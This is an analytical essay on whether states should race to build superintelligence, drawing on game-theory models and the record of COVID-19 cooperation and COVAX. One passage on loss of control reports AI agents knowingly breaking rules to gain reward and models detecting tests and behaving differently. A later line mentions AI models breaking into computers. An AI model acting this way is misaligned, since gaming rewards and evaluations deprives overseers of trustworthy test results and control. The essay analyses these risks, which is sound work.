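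Aschenbrenner's forecasts have given the argument considerable credibility. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker article that credits him with foreseeing enormous spending on AI infrastructure, Chinese espionage against AI companies, trouble for traditional software firms, and AI that outperforms people with doctorates. These forecasts are impressive, but they don't show whether a lead in AI wins wars or whether rivals would cheat on a treaty. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which scores the dated predictions in *Situational Awareness*, rates them as more accurate on computing and energy than on politics, and the case for racing depends heavily on the politics.

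### Being overtaken, going to war and losing control

Rendall and colleagues answer that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers. The simplest is that it might lose, since at most one side can win. They offer little direct evidence for this, though other parts of their article support it. Unsafe AI is quicker to build than safe AI, so a race favours the most reckless competitor, and some analysts think espionage would soon erase any lead.

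The risk of losing is by itself a poor argument against racing, because a country that doesn't compete can be overtaken too. It becomes a good one if the rival would not have raced otherwise, so a lot depends on whether China would race anyway. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see secrecy and technology controls at the level of the nuclear arms race, and they note that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from policies that favour competition. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for example, has stressed the importance of measures to speed up American innovation and slow down rivals.

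This evidence is fairly persuasive about the present but less so about the future. Aschenbrenner predicted what China would do once it took AGI seriously, so a lack of visible effort before then is consistent with his prediction. A secret programme would also leave few public traces. Still, if China has not yet started racing towards AGI, an American sprint to get there first could cause it to start.

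Faster automation of warfare could make war more likely by leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. A government that was losing ground might also let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions is a precedent. AI is also much harder to count than missiles or planes, so two governments could disagree about which was stronger and go to war with both expecting to win. The fighting could start in Taiwan, where a large share of the most advanced chips are made.

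Rendall and colleagues are less sure that fear of falling behind would lead to a preventive attack. States have started preventive wars before, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction will not risk a nuclear war to stop it. That might change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The United States has risked nuclear war before, during the Cuban missile crisis.

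In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that the prize would be as large as Aschenbrenner thinks. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would need an extremely complex operation to work the first time, without any realistic test. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep critical systems off computer networks. If Fearon is right, even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail might still strike first.

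Some of the evidence on loss of control concerns whether AI systems could escape control at all. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and the company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They also note that leading models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. None of this shows that a catastrophe is likely, and the article quotes a review of the evidence that advises against extreme confidence either way.

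The article relies more on reasoning for the other part, whether a race makes things worse. Racing leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on the problem. Some formal models also predict that competitors will cut corners. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Fearon, says that competition is already leading AI companies to cut corners. This is useful evidence because these companies so far face only ordinary commercial rivals, not the fear of national defeat.

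Rendall and colleagues also dispute that a lead would bring safety. Aschenbrenner assumed that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and could then intimidate China or disarm it without unacceptable losses. He also assumed that the US government would want to use its lead to work on safety, whereas the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people want. Even a two-year lead would not make anyone safer if the leader used all of that time to extend it. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

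Not all of their proposals depend on a treaty. No state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share any method that prevents this. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Like the discovery of a vaccine, a reliable method for controlling AI would be a best-shot good, meaning a public good whose level depends on the single largest contribution. Scientists cooperated well on that kind of problem in 2020, so this part of the pandemic record is encouraging.

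People who favour racing can mostly read the pandemic record as confirming their view. Governments kept masks and vaccines for their own people when these were scarce, and a country that expects the same with AI will want to be the one that has it. More evidence that AI is dangerous will not necessarily change their minds, because Aschenbrenner expects alarm about AI and ambition to build it to grow together. They would have more reason to reconsider if a lead turned out not to last or to be unable to overcome nuclear weapons, or if inspectors could detect cheating in time. Evidence that the winner would probably lose control of its own system would matter most. Aschenbrenner considers that problem solvable, and without that assumption a country would have no more reason to want to win the race than to want a virus.

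### AI as a technology to absorb

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan agree with Aschenbrenner that AI will keep improving quickly and could transform society, but they disagree with him about what sets the pace. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announced their new research organisation, STABL, they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will hold AI back more than any limit on its abilities. Their argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as something like a separate species.

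Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. Many people who expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases ignore the trials. Many sceptics point them out but don't ask what could be done about the delay. Kapoor and colleagues would also ask how trials could become faster without becoming less safe.

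They place these attitudes on a chart with two axes, one for taking AI's potential seriously and one for taking such bottlenecks seriously. In their view, many heads of AI companies take only AI's potential seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing AI down. People who want to protect existing professions and institutions from disruption take only the bottlenecks seriously. The "missing quadrant" of the title is for people who take both seriously. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a century of military progress in under a decade would put him close to the company heads. If armies and factories limit the pace of that progress, a few months' lead in AI models gives a much smaller military advantage than he supposes, which weakens both the case for racing and the case for a treaty against racing.

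Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection that doesn't depend on keeping AI from people who would misuse it. They favour a broad mix of defences and call resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected. Power grids and other essential services are an obvious place to build it. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. The United States can act on this without any other government's agreement.

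The strongest challenge to this view is the possibility that AI will automate AI research, since progress might then become too fast for institutions to keep up. Kapoor and colleagues say they take that prospect seriously and want early warning of it. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to check, on which AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, which is wise because such results can go out of date quickly. The result may also be less reassuring than it looks, because AI could speed up research a great deal by doing only the parts that are easy to check while people do the rest.

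A harder problem for the resilience view is that a country can strengthen its own hospitals and power stations but cannot make another country's AI developers careful. How much this matters depends on the danger. Secure software makes a hospital safer from hackers, whatever country they or their AI come from. Resilience helps much less against an uncontrolled AI system that is better at attacking than any country is at defending, and it does little to stop a rival from gaining a military advantage. Protection against loss of control may be a weakest-link good, a public good whose level depends on the party that contributes least, in which case one careless developer could undo everyone else's precautions.

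Kapoor and colleagues could reply that bottlenecks would also slow down a dangerous foreign system. Some would, such as the need to build factories. But many of the bottlenecks they describe exist because people insist on permission, testing and professional judgement before they use something new. An attacker can skip these steps, as happened in 2026 when AI models broke into other people's computers.

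The pandemic is also a troubling precedent for plans that rely on resilience. Krakovna's examples of failure were mostly domestic, so they are stronger evidence against a plan based on preparation at home than against a treaty. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that institutions need serious reform, but the continued neglect of pandemic defences suggests that even a disaster may not bring it about.

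The clearest way to change the minds of people who hold these views is through their own tests. If AI agents produced open-ended research that expert reviewers accepted, and AI progress sped up as a result, there would be less reason to expect institutions to have time to adapt. A serious attack that started abroad and overwhelmed a well-prepared country would strengthen the case for a treaty even if AI progress did not speed up.

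## Why states failed against a virus that none of them wanted

Governments that are racing to build the best AI have an obvious reason not to cooperate. Governments also cooperated poorly against COVID-19, which Busby found puzzling because none of them stood to gain from its spread. But governments that all want to stop a virus can still doubt whether the others will do their part, and they can disagree about who should pay and who should get the first vaccines.

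### The least careful country

The economists Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, treat virus control as a weakest-link good. If one country relaxes its measures and has a serious outbreak, travellers will carry the virus to the others. In the model each country chooses an effort q, which stands for how strict and how good its virus control is. Q is the lowest effort that any country makes. A country's payoff is

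B(Q) − C(q)

so its benefit B depends on the least careful country, while its cost C depends on its own effort. Each further step of control brings a smaller benefit than the one before and costs more. A country that had only itself to consider would therefore stop at the level where one more step costs as much as it brings. Caparrós and Finus call this its autarky level.

Suppose a country has an autarky level of 6 and all the others make an effort of 3. If it goes above 3, its costs rise but its benefit doesn't, because Q stays at 3. If it goes below 3, it lowers Q and loses more in benefit than it saves in cost. Its best reply is therefore exactly 3, and by the same reasoning it would match the others at 5, at 2 or at zero. The model has many equilibria, situations in which no country can gain by changing its effort alone. Every common level of effort from zero up to the lowest autarky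 level in the group is an equilibrium. All the countries prefer the highest of these, but a country that raises its effort first bears the extra cost and gains nothing until every other country follows. This is a trust dilemma with many players rather than a free-rider problem, since a country that reduces its effort lowers its own benefit too.

If the countries are all alike, they only need to settle on the best equilibrium. Unequal countries have a further problem, which an invented example can show. Suppose each unit of Q is worth 6 to a rich country and 2 to a poor one, and an effort of q costs either of them q²/2. Their autarky levels are then 6 and 2. The poor country stops at 2, so the rich one does too, and their payoffs are 10 and 2. If both made an effort of 4, the rich country would get 16 and the poor one nothing. The total would rise from 12 to 16, the most they can reach together,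 but the poor country would refuse. If the rich country paid it 4, their payoffs would be 12 and 4, and both would be better off than at an effort of 2.

In the model, a treaty without such transfers achieves nothing, because the least willing country always does better outside it. With transfers, that country and any one partner can form a treaty that neither wants to leave, since leaving would return both to the worse result. Caparrós and Finus also found that great inequality helps, because a single country that is much more willing than the rest can hold a worldwide treaty together by paying the others to stay. However, the treaties that hold together most easily tend to be those with the least to gain. They concluded in August 2020 that cooperation between rich and poor countries was necessary and likely to succeed.

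But the model exaggerates how much countries depended on each other. A lockdown in 2020 relieved a country's own hospitals even if its neighbours did nothing, so the benefit depended on both the country's own effort, q, and the total effort, Q. Countries could also close their borders. Caparrós and Finus cite an experiment in which players who could exclude others from their group reached the best possible result, but they doubted that closed borders would work for long in a connected world.

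The weakest-link description fits eradication better, because a disease can spread again from one remaining pocket of infection. Health authorities have declared two of the three types of wild polio eradicated, but they are still fighting the third after many years. Smallpox has been eradicated, so states can succeed at a problem with this structure. Caparrós and Finus point out that smallpox caused rich countries little economic disruption, whereas COVID-19 disrupted economies and social life almost everywhere. COVID-19 also cost much more to control, which made it harder for states to do their part.

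### The lowest number

Even identical players with nothing to quarrel about can end up at the worst equilibrium. In 1990 the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment in which groups of 14 to 16 people each chose a whole number from 1 to 7, over ten rounds. A player's payoff in cents was 60 + 20 × (the lowest number anyone in the group chose) − 10 × (the player's own number). These are some of the results a player could get:

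| Own number | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 130 | 70 | 10 |
| **4** | – | 100 | 40 |
| **1** | – | – | 70 |

Everyone does best if all choose 7, but a player who chooses 1 gets 70 cents whatever the others do. *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2011) reports that none of the seven groups ever had a lowest number above 4, and none kept it above 1 for more than three rounds. In two groups it was 1 in every round.

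Practice at succeeding did not prevent the slide. In some sessions the experimenters temporarily removed the cost of choosing a high number, and the players quickly moved to the best result. When the cost returned, so did the slide, according to *When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments by Devetag and Ortmann. Other researchers have repeated the original result with groups as small as six.

Caparrós and Finus attribute the slide to the fear of mistakes. Suppose a player expects all the others to choose 7, but thinks each has a small, independent chance of choosing 1 by mistake. Let p be the chance that nobody makes this mistake. Choosing 7 then pays 130 cents with probability p and 10 cents otherwise, for an average of 10 + 120p. Choosing 1 always pays 70 cents, so 7 is better only if p is above one half. Choosing a number in between doesn't help, because the average payoff rises with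 each step down if p is below one half and with each step up if p is above it.

If each of n other players slips with probability s, the chance that nobody slips is (1 − s)ⁿ. The slip rate a careful player can tolerate falls quickly as the group grows:

| Other players | Highest slip rate at which choosing 7 still pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 7 | about 9.4% |
| 192 | about 0.36% |

The last row represents a member of the United Nations, which has 192 fellow members. Trusting them would make sense only if each slipped less than about once in 277 times. A player who suspects that others are making this calculation also has another reason to choose 1, even if nobody has slipped yet. When Caparrós and colleagues ran the game and modelled it with players who sometimes err, they found that 1 was the nearly certain choice if players had almost any concern for avoiding errors that lowered their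 payoffs.

Slips were common in 2020. Caparrós and Finus mention that Britain abandoned its initial herd immunity strategy, that many people considered Sweden's lax approach a mistake, and that American states rushed to reopen and then had to reverse course. Still, the calculation overstates the harm to careful countries. In the game, one slip costs a careful player 120 of 130 cents, but in the pandemic a careful country still saved many of its own people.

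Devetag and Ortmann think economists have made too much of the slide. They conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. In pairs, players who kept the same partner over repeated rounds reached the best result, but players who changed partners did not. Larger groups did better when choosing high numbers cost less, when they played more rounds, or when they could raise their numbers in small steps. Another researcher got large groups to succeed by starting with two people and adding others slowly.

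Public instructions can also help. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit gave students a written message telling them to choose the highest number. This worked in groups with fixed membership if someone also read the message aloud, so that all the players knew the others had heard it. Groups whose members changed needed a bonus. Merely announcing intentions works less well. In one experiment, everyone in eight groups of nine could state in advance what they planned to choose, but only one group chose 7 throughout.

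States resemble the experimental groups that coordinated successfully. They deal with the same partners for decades, talk constantly, and in 2020 had the WHO to give them all the same public advice. But the WHO changed its advice as evidence came in, and many governments ignored it. There were also far more countries than players in any of the experimental groups. The experiments make the failure of 2020 less puzzling than a two-player stag hunt would suggest, but they do not show that it was inevitable.

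A treaty can remove much of the risk. Caparrós and colleagues ran a version of the game in which players could announce that they wanted to join a team. If everyone who had announced then confirmed, the team formed. Each member then proposed a number, and the lowest proposal applied to all of them. A member could safely propose 7, because if someone else proposed 3, the whole team's number would be 3. Players confirmed their teams about 90 per cent of the time, and the lowest numbers were typically between 4 and 7 instead of close to 1. The unanimity rule, which diplomats often complain paralyses international bodies, protected members from each other's mistakes here because all the players had the same payoffs and so wanted the same number.

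### Discoveries and doses

Discovering a vaccine is a best-shot good, so one success is enough for everybody, and no careless country can undo it. The danger is that everyone waits for somebody else to pay. A rich government with much to gain may pay anyway, as the American government did in 2020 when it put billions into vaccine development. It did not have to trust any other government for the spending to be worthwhile.

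Controlling the virus is a public good, but the vaccine doses and masks that help control it are not. While doses are scarce, a government that sends some abroad protects fewer of its own people. It gets some benefit back if the virus spreads less in other countries, but that benefit is smaller, later and less visible to voters than the benefit of using the doses at home.

In August 2020, Caparrós and Finus predicted that providing a vaccine to all would eventually be a weakest-link problem, which rich countries would have a strong reason to solve by helping poor ones. That may be right for eradication, but the prediction went wrong because when a vaccine protects the people who get it, a rich country can obtain most of the benefit by vaccinating at home first.

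Virus samples are harder to classify. A laboratory can grow more of a virus, and the virus's genetic sequence is easy to copy. But at first only the country where an outbreak begins has samples, and it can decide who gets them and on what terms. A sample is therefore scarce only while its owner withholds it, and the same is true of the file that contains an AI model.

### COVAX

Governments knew that rich countries might buy up the vaccines, because they had done so in the influenza pandemic of 2009. The WHO, the children's agency UNICEF, the vaccine fund CEPI, and Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, launched COVAX in April 2020 to try to prevent this from happening again. Eventually 193 countries took part. The plan was to pool their demand, order several vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and give each country enough for the people at highest risk before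 any country moved on to the rest.

The WHO estimated that doses for about 20 per cent of the population would cover health workers, old people and others at high risk in most countries. The target for the end of 2021 was therefore up to 2 billion doses (Gavi, 2023). About 950 million would go free to lower-income countries, up to 950 million to richer countries that paid for their own, and up to 100 million to refugees and others whom no government was likely to vaccinate.

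COVAX doses first reached people in lower-income countries in January 2021, only 39 days after vaccination had begun in rich ones. Supplies then faltered. Wealthy countries had bought much of the early production while COVAX was still signing up members and raising money, as COVAX (2021) complained in a joint statement that September. COVAX had also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When a severe second wave struck India, the government effectively banned vaccine exports from April 2021, and hundreds of millions of doses meant for COVAX stayed in the country.

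India's export ban shows that hoarding can be hard to call a simple failure. India put the diverted doses to good use. More than 80 per cent of its vaccinations in 2021 used the vaccine that Gavi had helped the Serum Institute to make, and the whole Indian campaign prevented an estimated 3.6 million deaths that year. Few governments would have exported those doses during such a wave. The clearer loss to the world came when one country gave doses to people at low risk while nurses and old people in another had none.

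By 8 September 2021 COVAX had delivered 240 million doses. About 80 per cent of people in high-income and upper-middle-income countries had received a first dose, compared with 20 per cent in the poorer half of the world's countries. COVAX lowered its forecast for the year to 1.425 billion doses and asked countries with high coverage to give up their places in the manufacturers' queues. Deliveries then rose to a record 309 million doses in December, but the total for 2021 was only a little over 900 million, according to The Hill's *Despite late-year push, Covax falls 1 billion vaccines short of 2021 goal*.

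That is less than half of the headline target. Gavi emphasises instead that 830 million of the doses went to lower-income countries, 88 per cent of the 950 million COVAX had planned for them, and that COVAX delivered the rest by mid-January 2022. Both figures are correct, and the 88 per cent is a fairer measure of what COVAX did for poor countries over the year, but it does not show how late most of the doses came. Several months of delay mattered a great deal because the virus was already everywhere.

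In 2022 the shortage became a surplus. By 20 May, COVAX (2022) had access to enough vaccine to protect 70 per cent of people in 91 lower-income countries, but low demand and a lack of money and staff to give the injections limited vaccination. COVAX had delivered 1.9 billion doses in total by the end of the year, and it closed on 31 December 2023. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), an independent review, found that COVAX had made a large difference in the poorest countries without fully achieving its aim of equal access. COVAX prevented over 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries by the end of 2022, according to modelling it commissioned from Imperial College London.

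By late November 2023, COVAX had received about 926 million doses as donations and 1,055 million through its own purchase agreements, according to Gavi's *COVAX data brief* (2023). Rich countries were willing to give away vaccine on a huge scale, but large quantities came when they had more than they needed. RTI International's evaluators suspect that donors pressed COVAX to keep accepting doses in 2022 and 2023. Some recipient countries complained that the vaccine arrived close to its expiry date.

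In game-theory terms, the scramble for vaccines in early 2021 looks like a prisoner's dilemma for many of the countries in it. A government that relied only on COVAX while others made private deals would have put its people at the back of the queue, so governments joined COVAX and made private deals as well. For the very richest buyers, which could expect to get vaccines first, it may have been closer to deadlock. A fair distribution would have made their own citizens wait months longer, in return for a somewhat smaller risk of new variants and a quicker recovery of world trade. It is uncertain whether these countries would have been better off with that trade-off, and most of them acted as though they would not.

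### The dispute over virus samples

Poor countries learned from this that they had some bargaining power. They did not own the vaccine factories, but the next dangerous virus might well appear on their territory, and manufacturers would then need samples or at least its genetic sequence. In 2020 a Shanghai laboratory posted the sequence of the COVID-19 virus online without asking for anything in return. Many governments would now like a promise of vaccines before they do the same.

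The WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, which the WHO describes as legally binding and the first of its kind. They postponed its most contentious part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which would set out how countries share dangerous viruses and bacteria and what they get from the products companies develop with them. The agreement cannot operate without the annex. Negotiations on it began in July 2025, and on 22 May 2026, with no deal in sight, the member states extended the talks by another year.

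*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two designs that had been proposed by July 2026, a "federated" model from the Africa Group and a "hybrid" model from the European Union. Both would use a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO, existing sequence databases, and binding contracts with users of the material. Under the African proposal, samples and data would always stay with the country or region that supplied them. A manufacturer would have to accept the supplier's access terms and also sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. The European proposal differs on where samples and data should be held, the conditions under which countries would share them, and when a company's obligation to share benefits begins.

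The parties also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts, so that every company faces the same terms, or only minimum requirements, leaving the WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer separately. More than 80 states, mostly in the Africa Group and an alliance called the Group for Equity, submitted their own draft contracts in December 2025. The choice matters most in an emergency, when a company with the only working vaccine could demand favorable terms.

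This dispute stems from a disagreement about how much samples are worth. Some negotiators think manufacturers will get the sequences anyway, which would make withholding them a weak threat. According to Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, Pakistan replied for its region in November 2026 that having a sequence available somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. Pakistan added that countries will share quickly when they can see what they will get in return. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, warned against "access by design and benefit by convenience".

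The European negotiator, Americo Zampetti, complained in September that ideological polarisation threatened to derail the whole agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*). That month's talks ended without consensus, although *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) described a calm mood and some convergence. Negotiators were still discussing basic matters, including the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, and some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

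The next round, from 2 to 13 November, did not produce a final text either. The member states restated their aim of finishing in time for the World Health Assembly, the WHO's annual meeting, in May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). As of early December 2026, almost seven years after the first COVID-19 cases, states have still not agreed on a system for exchanging virus samples for vaccines.

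Almost all of the parties would probably prefer any of these designs to no agreement. Their dispute is therefore more like the one between the United States and Canada over which of them should clean up the lakes, and is not a prisoner's dilemma. Each side holds out for its preferred version and hopes that the other will give way first. Requiring unanimity helped the players in the laboratory, but it makes holding out easier here, because the blocs want different things and each can block the result. Governments know who owns the factories, so they can tell which terms would favor them. They don't know where the next pandemic will start, which might help by giving them some reason to accept terms that are fair to everyone.

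### Where cooperation broke down

Much of this record fits the claim that cooperation against COVID-19 broke down most where the pandemic produced things that states wanted to keep:

| What was at stake | Reason to keep it from others | What states did |
|---|---|---|
| The first virus sequence | Weak | A laboratory published it within weeks |
| Results of drug trials | Weak | Researchers shared them |
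| Masks, spring 2020 | Strong | Dozens of governments restricted exports |
| Vaccine doses, 2021 | Strong | Rich countries bought early, producers banned exports |
| Vaccine doses, 2022 | Weak | Rich countries gave away large quantities |
| Future samples and sequences | Strong | Seventeen months of talks without a deal |
| Timing of lockdowns | None | Each government acted on its own, often late |

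The two rows on vaccine doses are the best evidence for the claim, because they involve the same product and mostly the same governments. The main change was that doses were no longer scarce. The comparison is imperfect, since by 2022 rich countries also faced more public criticism and knew more about the virus. But they would hardly have given so much for those reasons if they had still been short of vaccine. The history of samples also supports the claim. A sequence that a laboratory gave away in 2020 became a bargaining chip once poor countries saw what others could make from it and keep.

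Lockdown timing is the most important counterexample. No country can hoard a lockdown or gain by denying one to its neighbours, yet governments coordinated very little. They learned from countries that the virus had reached earlier but, as Caparrós and Finus noted, used the lessons for national strategies rather than a joint one. High costs at home and doubts about the danger seem to explain the delays better than any wish to hoard. Even a government that saw the danger might hesitate because, in the weakest-link model, strict measures achieve less if other countries don't match them. Some of the quarrels between governments, such as the one over the name "Wuhan virus", were also about blame rather than scarce goods.

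In other cases, states did share things they could have kept. COVAX raised more than $10 billion and signed up almost every country before anyone knew how many doses there would be. European governments stopped exports of medical equipment even to each other at the peak of the first wave, but they also sent respiratory equipment across borders, took in each other's patients and began to plan joint borrowing. Their long relationship and common institutions seem to have shortened the scramble within Europe, though they did not prevent it.

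Whether the claim holds therefore depends on what "broke down most" means. Open conflict, in which one government took or withheld what another needed, was mostly about scarce goods. But the largest loss of life may have come from slow action in early 2020, which let the virus reach nearly every country months before there was a vaccine to fight over. Scarce goods were enough to set governments against each other, but governments could also fail when there was nothing scarce to compete for.

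The late lockdowns are the better guide to how states may handle AI precautions, such as careful testing before release. These precautions are costly, their benefits are in doubt, and a careless party elsewhere can undo some of those benefits. The scramble for masks and vaccines is the better guide for advanced AI itself and the chips it runs on, because states can use these and keep them from others. Even this comparison may be too optimistic. Vaccine hoarding eased when rich countries had enough, since a vaccinated population has little use for more doses and the spare ones expire. By contrast, a government whose rival keeps improving its AI may never have enough.

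## Does an AI race leave states a reason to hold back?

A state that always wants more AI may still have a reason to slow down if the race could end in a disaster that harms everyone. Since 2016, researchers have built mathematical models to study when that reason is strong enough to change what states do. Most of the models have two rivals, a prize for coming first and a disaster that hits both, but they disagree about the effect of a worse disaster. In some, the threat of a bad enough disaster makes both rivals stop. In others it only makes an agreement possible, and in one it does not slow the race at all.

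Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the earliest of these models, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises it. Each competitor has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which represents its chance of avoiding disaster. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If two teams with capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 both choose a safety level of 1, they score −0.4 and −0.5. If the weaker team then cuts its safety level to 0.8, its score rises to −0.3 and it takes the lead, until the stronger team cuts its own safety level in response.

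In this model, everyone gets zero in a disaster, so a disaster is no worse for a team than total defeat. A team that expects to lose therefore has little reason to be careful. Later models allow a disaster to be worse than defeat, which makes a large difference to the results.

### RAND's model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, have two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects risks. Exactly one of them develops AGI first. It receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B, from using the technology once it spreads. At equal pace each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the careful country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between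 great powers. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Race** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Racing improves a country's chance of getting A instead of B, and this improvement is worth g = (0.5 − x)(A − B). If the rival holds back, a country that races gains g but loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when g is larger than c. When c is larger, neither country wants to start a race, and the game is a trust dilemma, which RAND calls a coordination game.

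For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be one quarter, so that g is 2. With a cost of 1, a country gets 7 from racing alone, 6 from joint restraint, 5 from a joint race and 3 from holding back alone, so both countries race. With a cost of 3, racing alone gives only 5, so a country does better to hold back and get 6 if its rival also holds back. But if the rival races, the country does better to race too, because it gets 3 rather than 1.

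However large c is, a country in this model has no reason to hold back alone. If its rival races, both countries suffer c anyway, and holding back only makes the country more likely to come second as well. A larger c does reduce how much a country needs to trust its rival. Holding back always gives up g and avoids c only if the rival holds back too, so it is worthwhile when the chance of that is above g/c. In the example, the chance must be above two in three when c is 3, but only above one in ten when c is 20.

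### What repetition changes

Repeated choices describe a race that lasts for years better than a single choice does. In RAND's second version, the countries choose again each round until one of them develops AGI. If both knew which round was the last, they would race in it, and so would have no reason to hold back in the round before, or in any earlier one. If neither knows, each can hold back for as long as the other does, and race in every round after the other stops holding back.

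If ordinary AI progress brings the same benefit each round at either pace, RAND's condition for keeping such a bargain reduces to c being larger than g multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in any one round. Cheating gives a country a one-round head start, which helps only if AGI arrives in that round, while the race that follows exposes both countries to the full danger. With g at 2, c at 1 and a one-in-ten chance of AGI per round, a country that cheats can expect to gain 0.2 and lose 1. The same numbers gave a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once.

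The bargain could fail if the chance of AGI per round rises above one half, because the head start would then be worth more than the danger it brings. A deal that has lasted for years could therefore collapse just as AGI comes within reach. Cheating is also more profitable when it stays hidden, and on these numbers seven secret rounds would be enough to make it worthwhile. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier when careful development earns more along the way than racing does. That would be the case if customers paid extra for reliable systems, but not if the faster developer captured the market.

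### How much trust restraint requires

Advocates of racing believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if this is true, the race is also far more dangerous. A system that could defeat any army would also be deadly if its makers lost control of it. And to leave every rival behind, it would have to improve so quickly that its makers would have hardly any time to work out how to control it.

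In RAND's terms, this means that A − B and c grow together. Abraham and colleagues treat them as separate and leave the link between them for later work. The link matters because the trust needed for restraint depends on the ratio of the prize, g, to the danger, c. If both double, the required trust stays the same, so higher stakes do not by themselves favour racing.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma and illustrate it with these payoffs:

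| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Their paper prints the two mixed cells the other way round, but only the order used here fits its definition of a trust dilemma. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back then has an average payoff of 10q, and racing has an average payoff of 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better when 9q is more than 1, so a state only needs to think the chance of its rival holding back is above one in nine. The threshold in the stag hunt with hares worth 3 was three in four. Because the threshold here is so low, they think an agreement could survive with imperfect inspections.

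However, the payoffs are only an illustration, and another example in the same paper leads to the opposite conclusion. In this example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90 per cent confident of controlling it. If it refrains, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead. China would then either lose control or dominate the United States, which a government concerned with national survival considers equally bad. Building carries a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome and refraining carries 20 per cent, so the United States builds, even though this puts all of humanity at risk.

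By the same reasoning, this government would refrain only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. This threshold is much higher than the table's one in nine because a lone builder usually gets what it wants in the example, but gets only 2 out of a possible 10 in the table. Katzke and Futerman can fairly reply that the example leaves out war and the damage to democracy at home. If those dangers raised the chance of disaster from building to 60 per cent, the government would refrain if it were more than 40 per cent sure that China would too. The main disagreement is over whether the dangers are that large.

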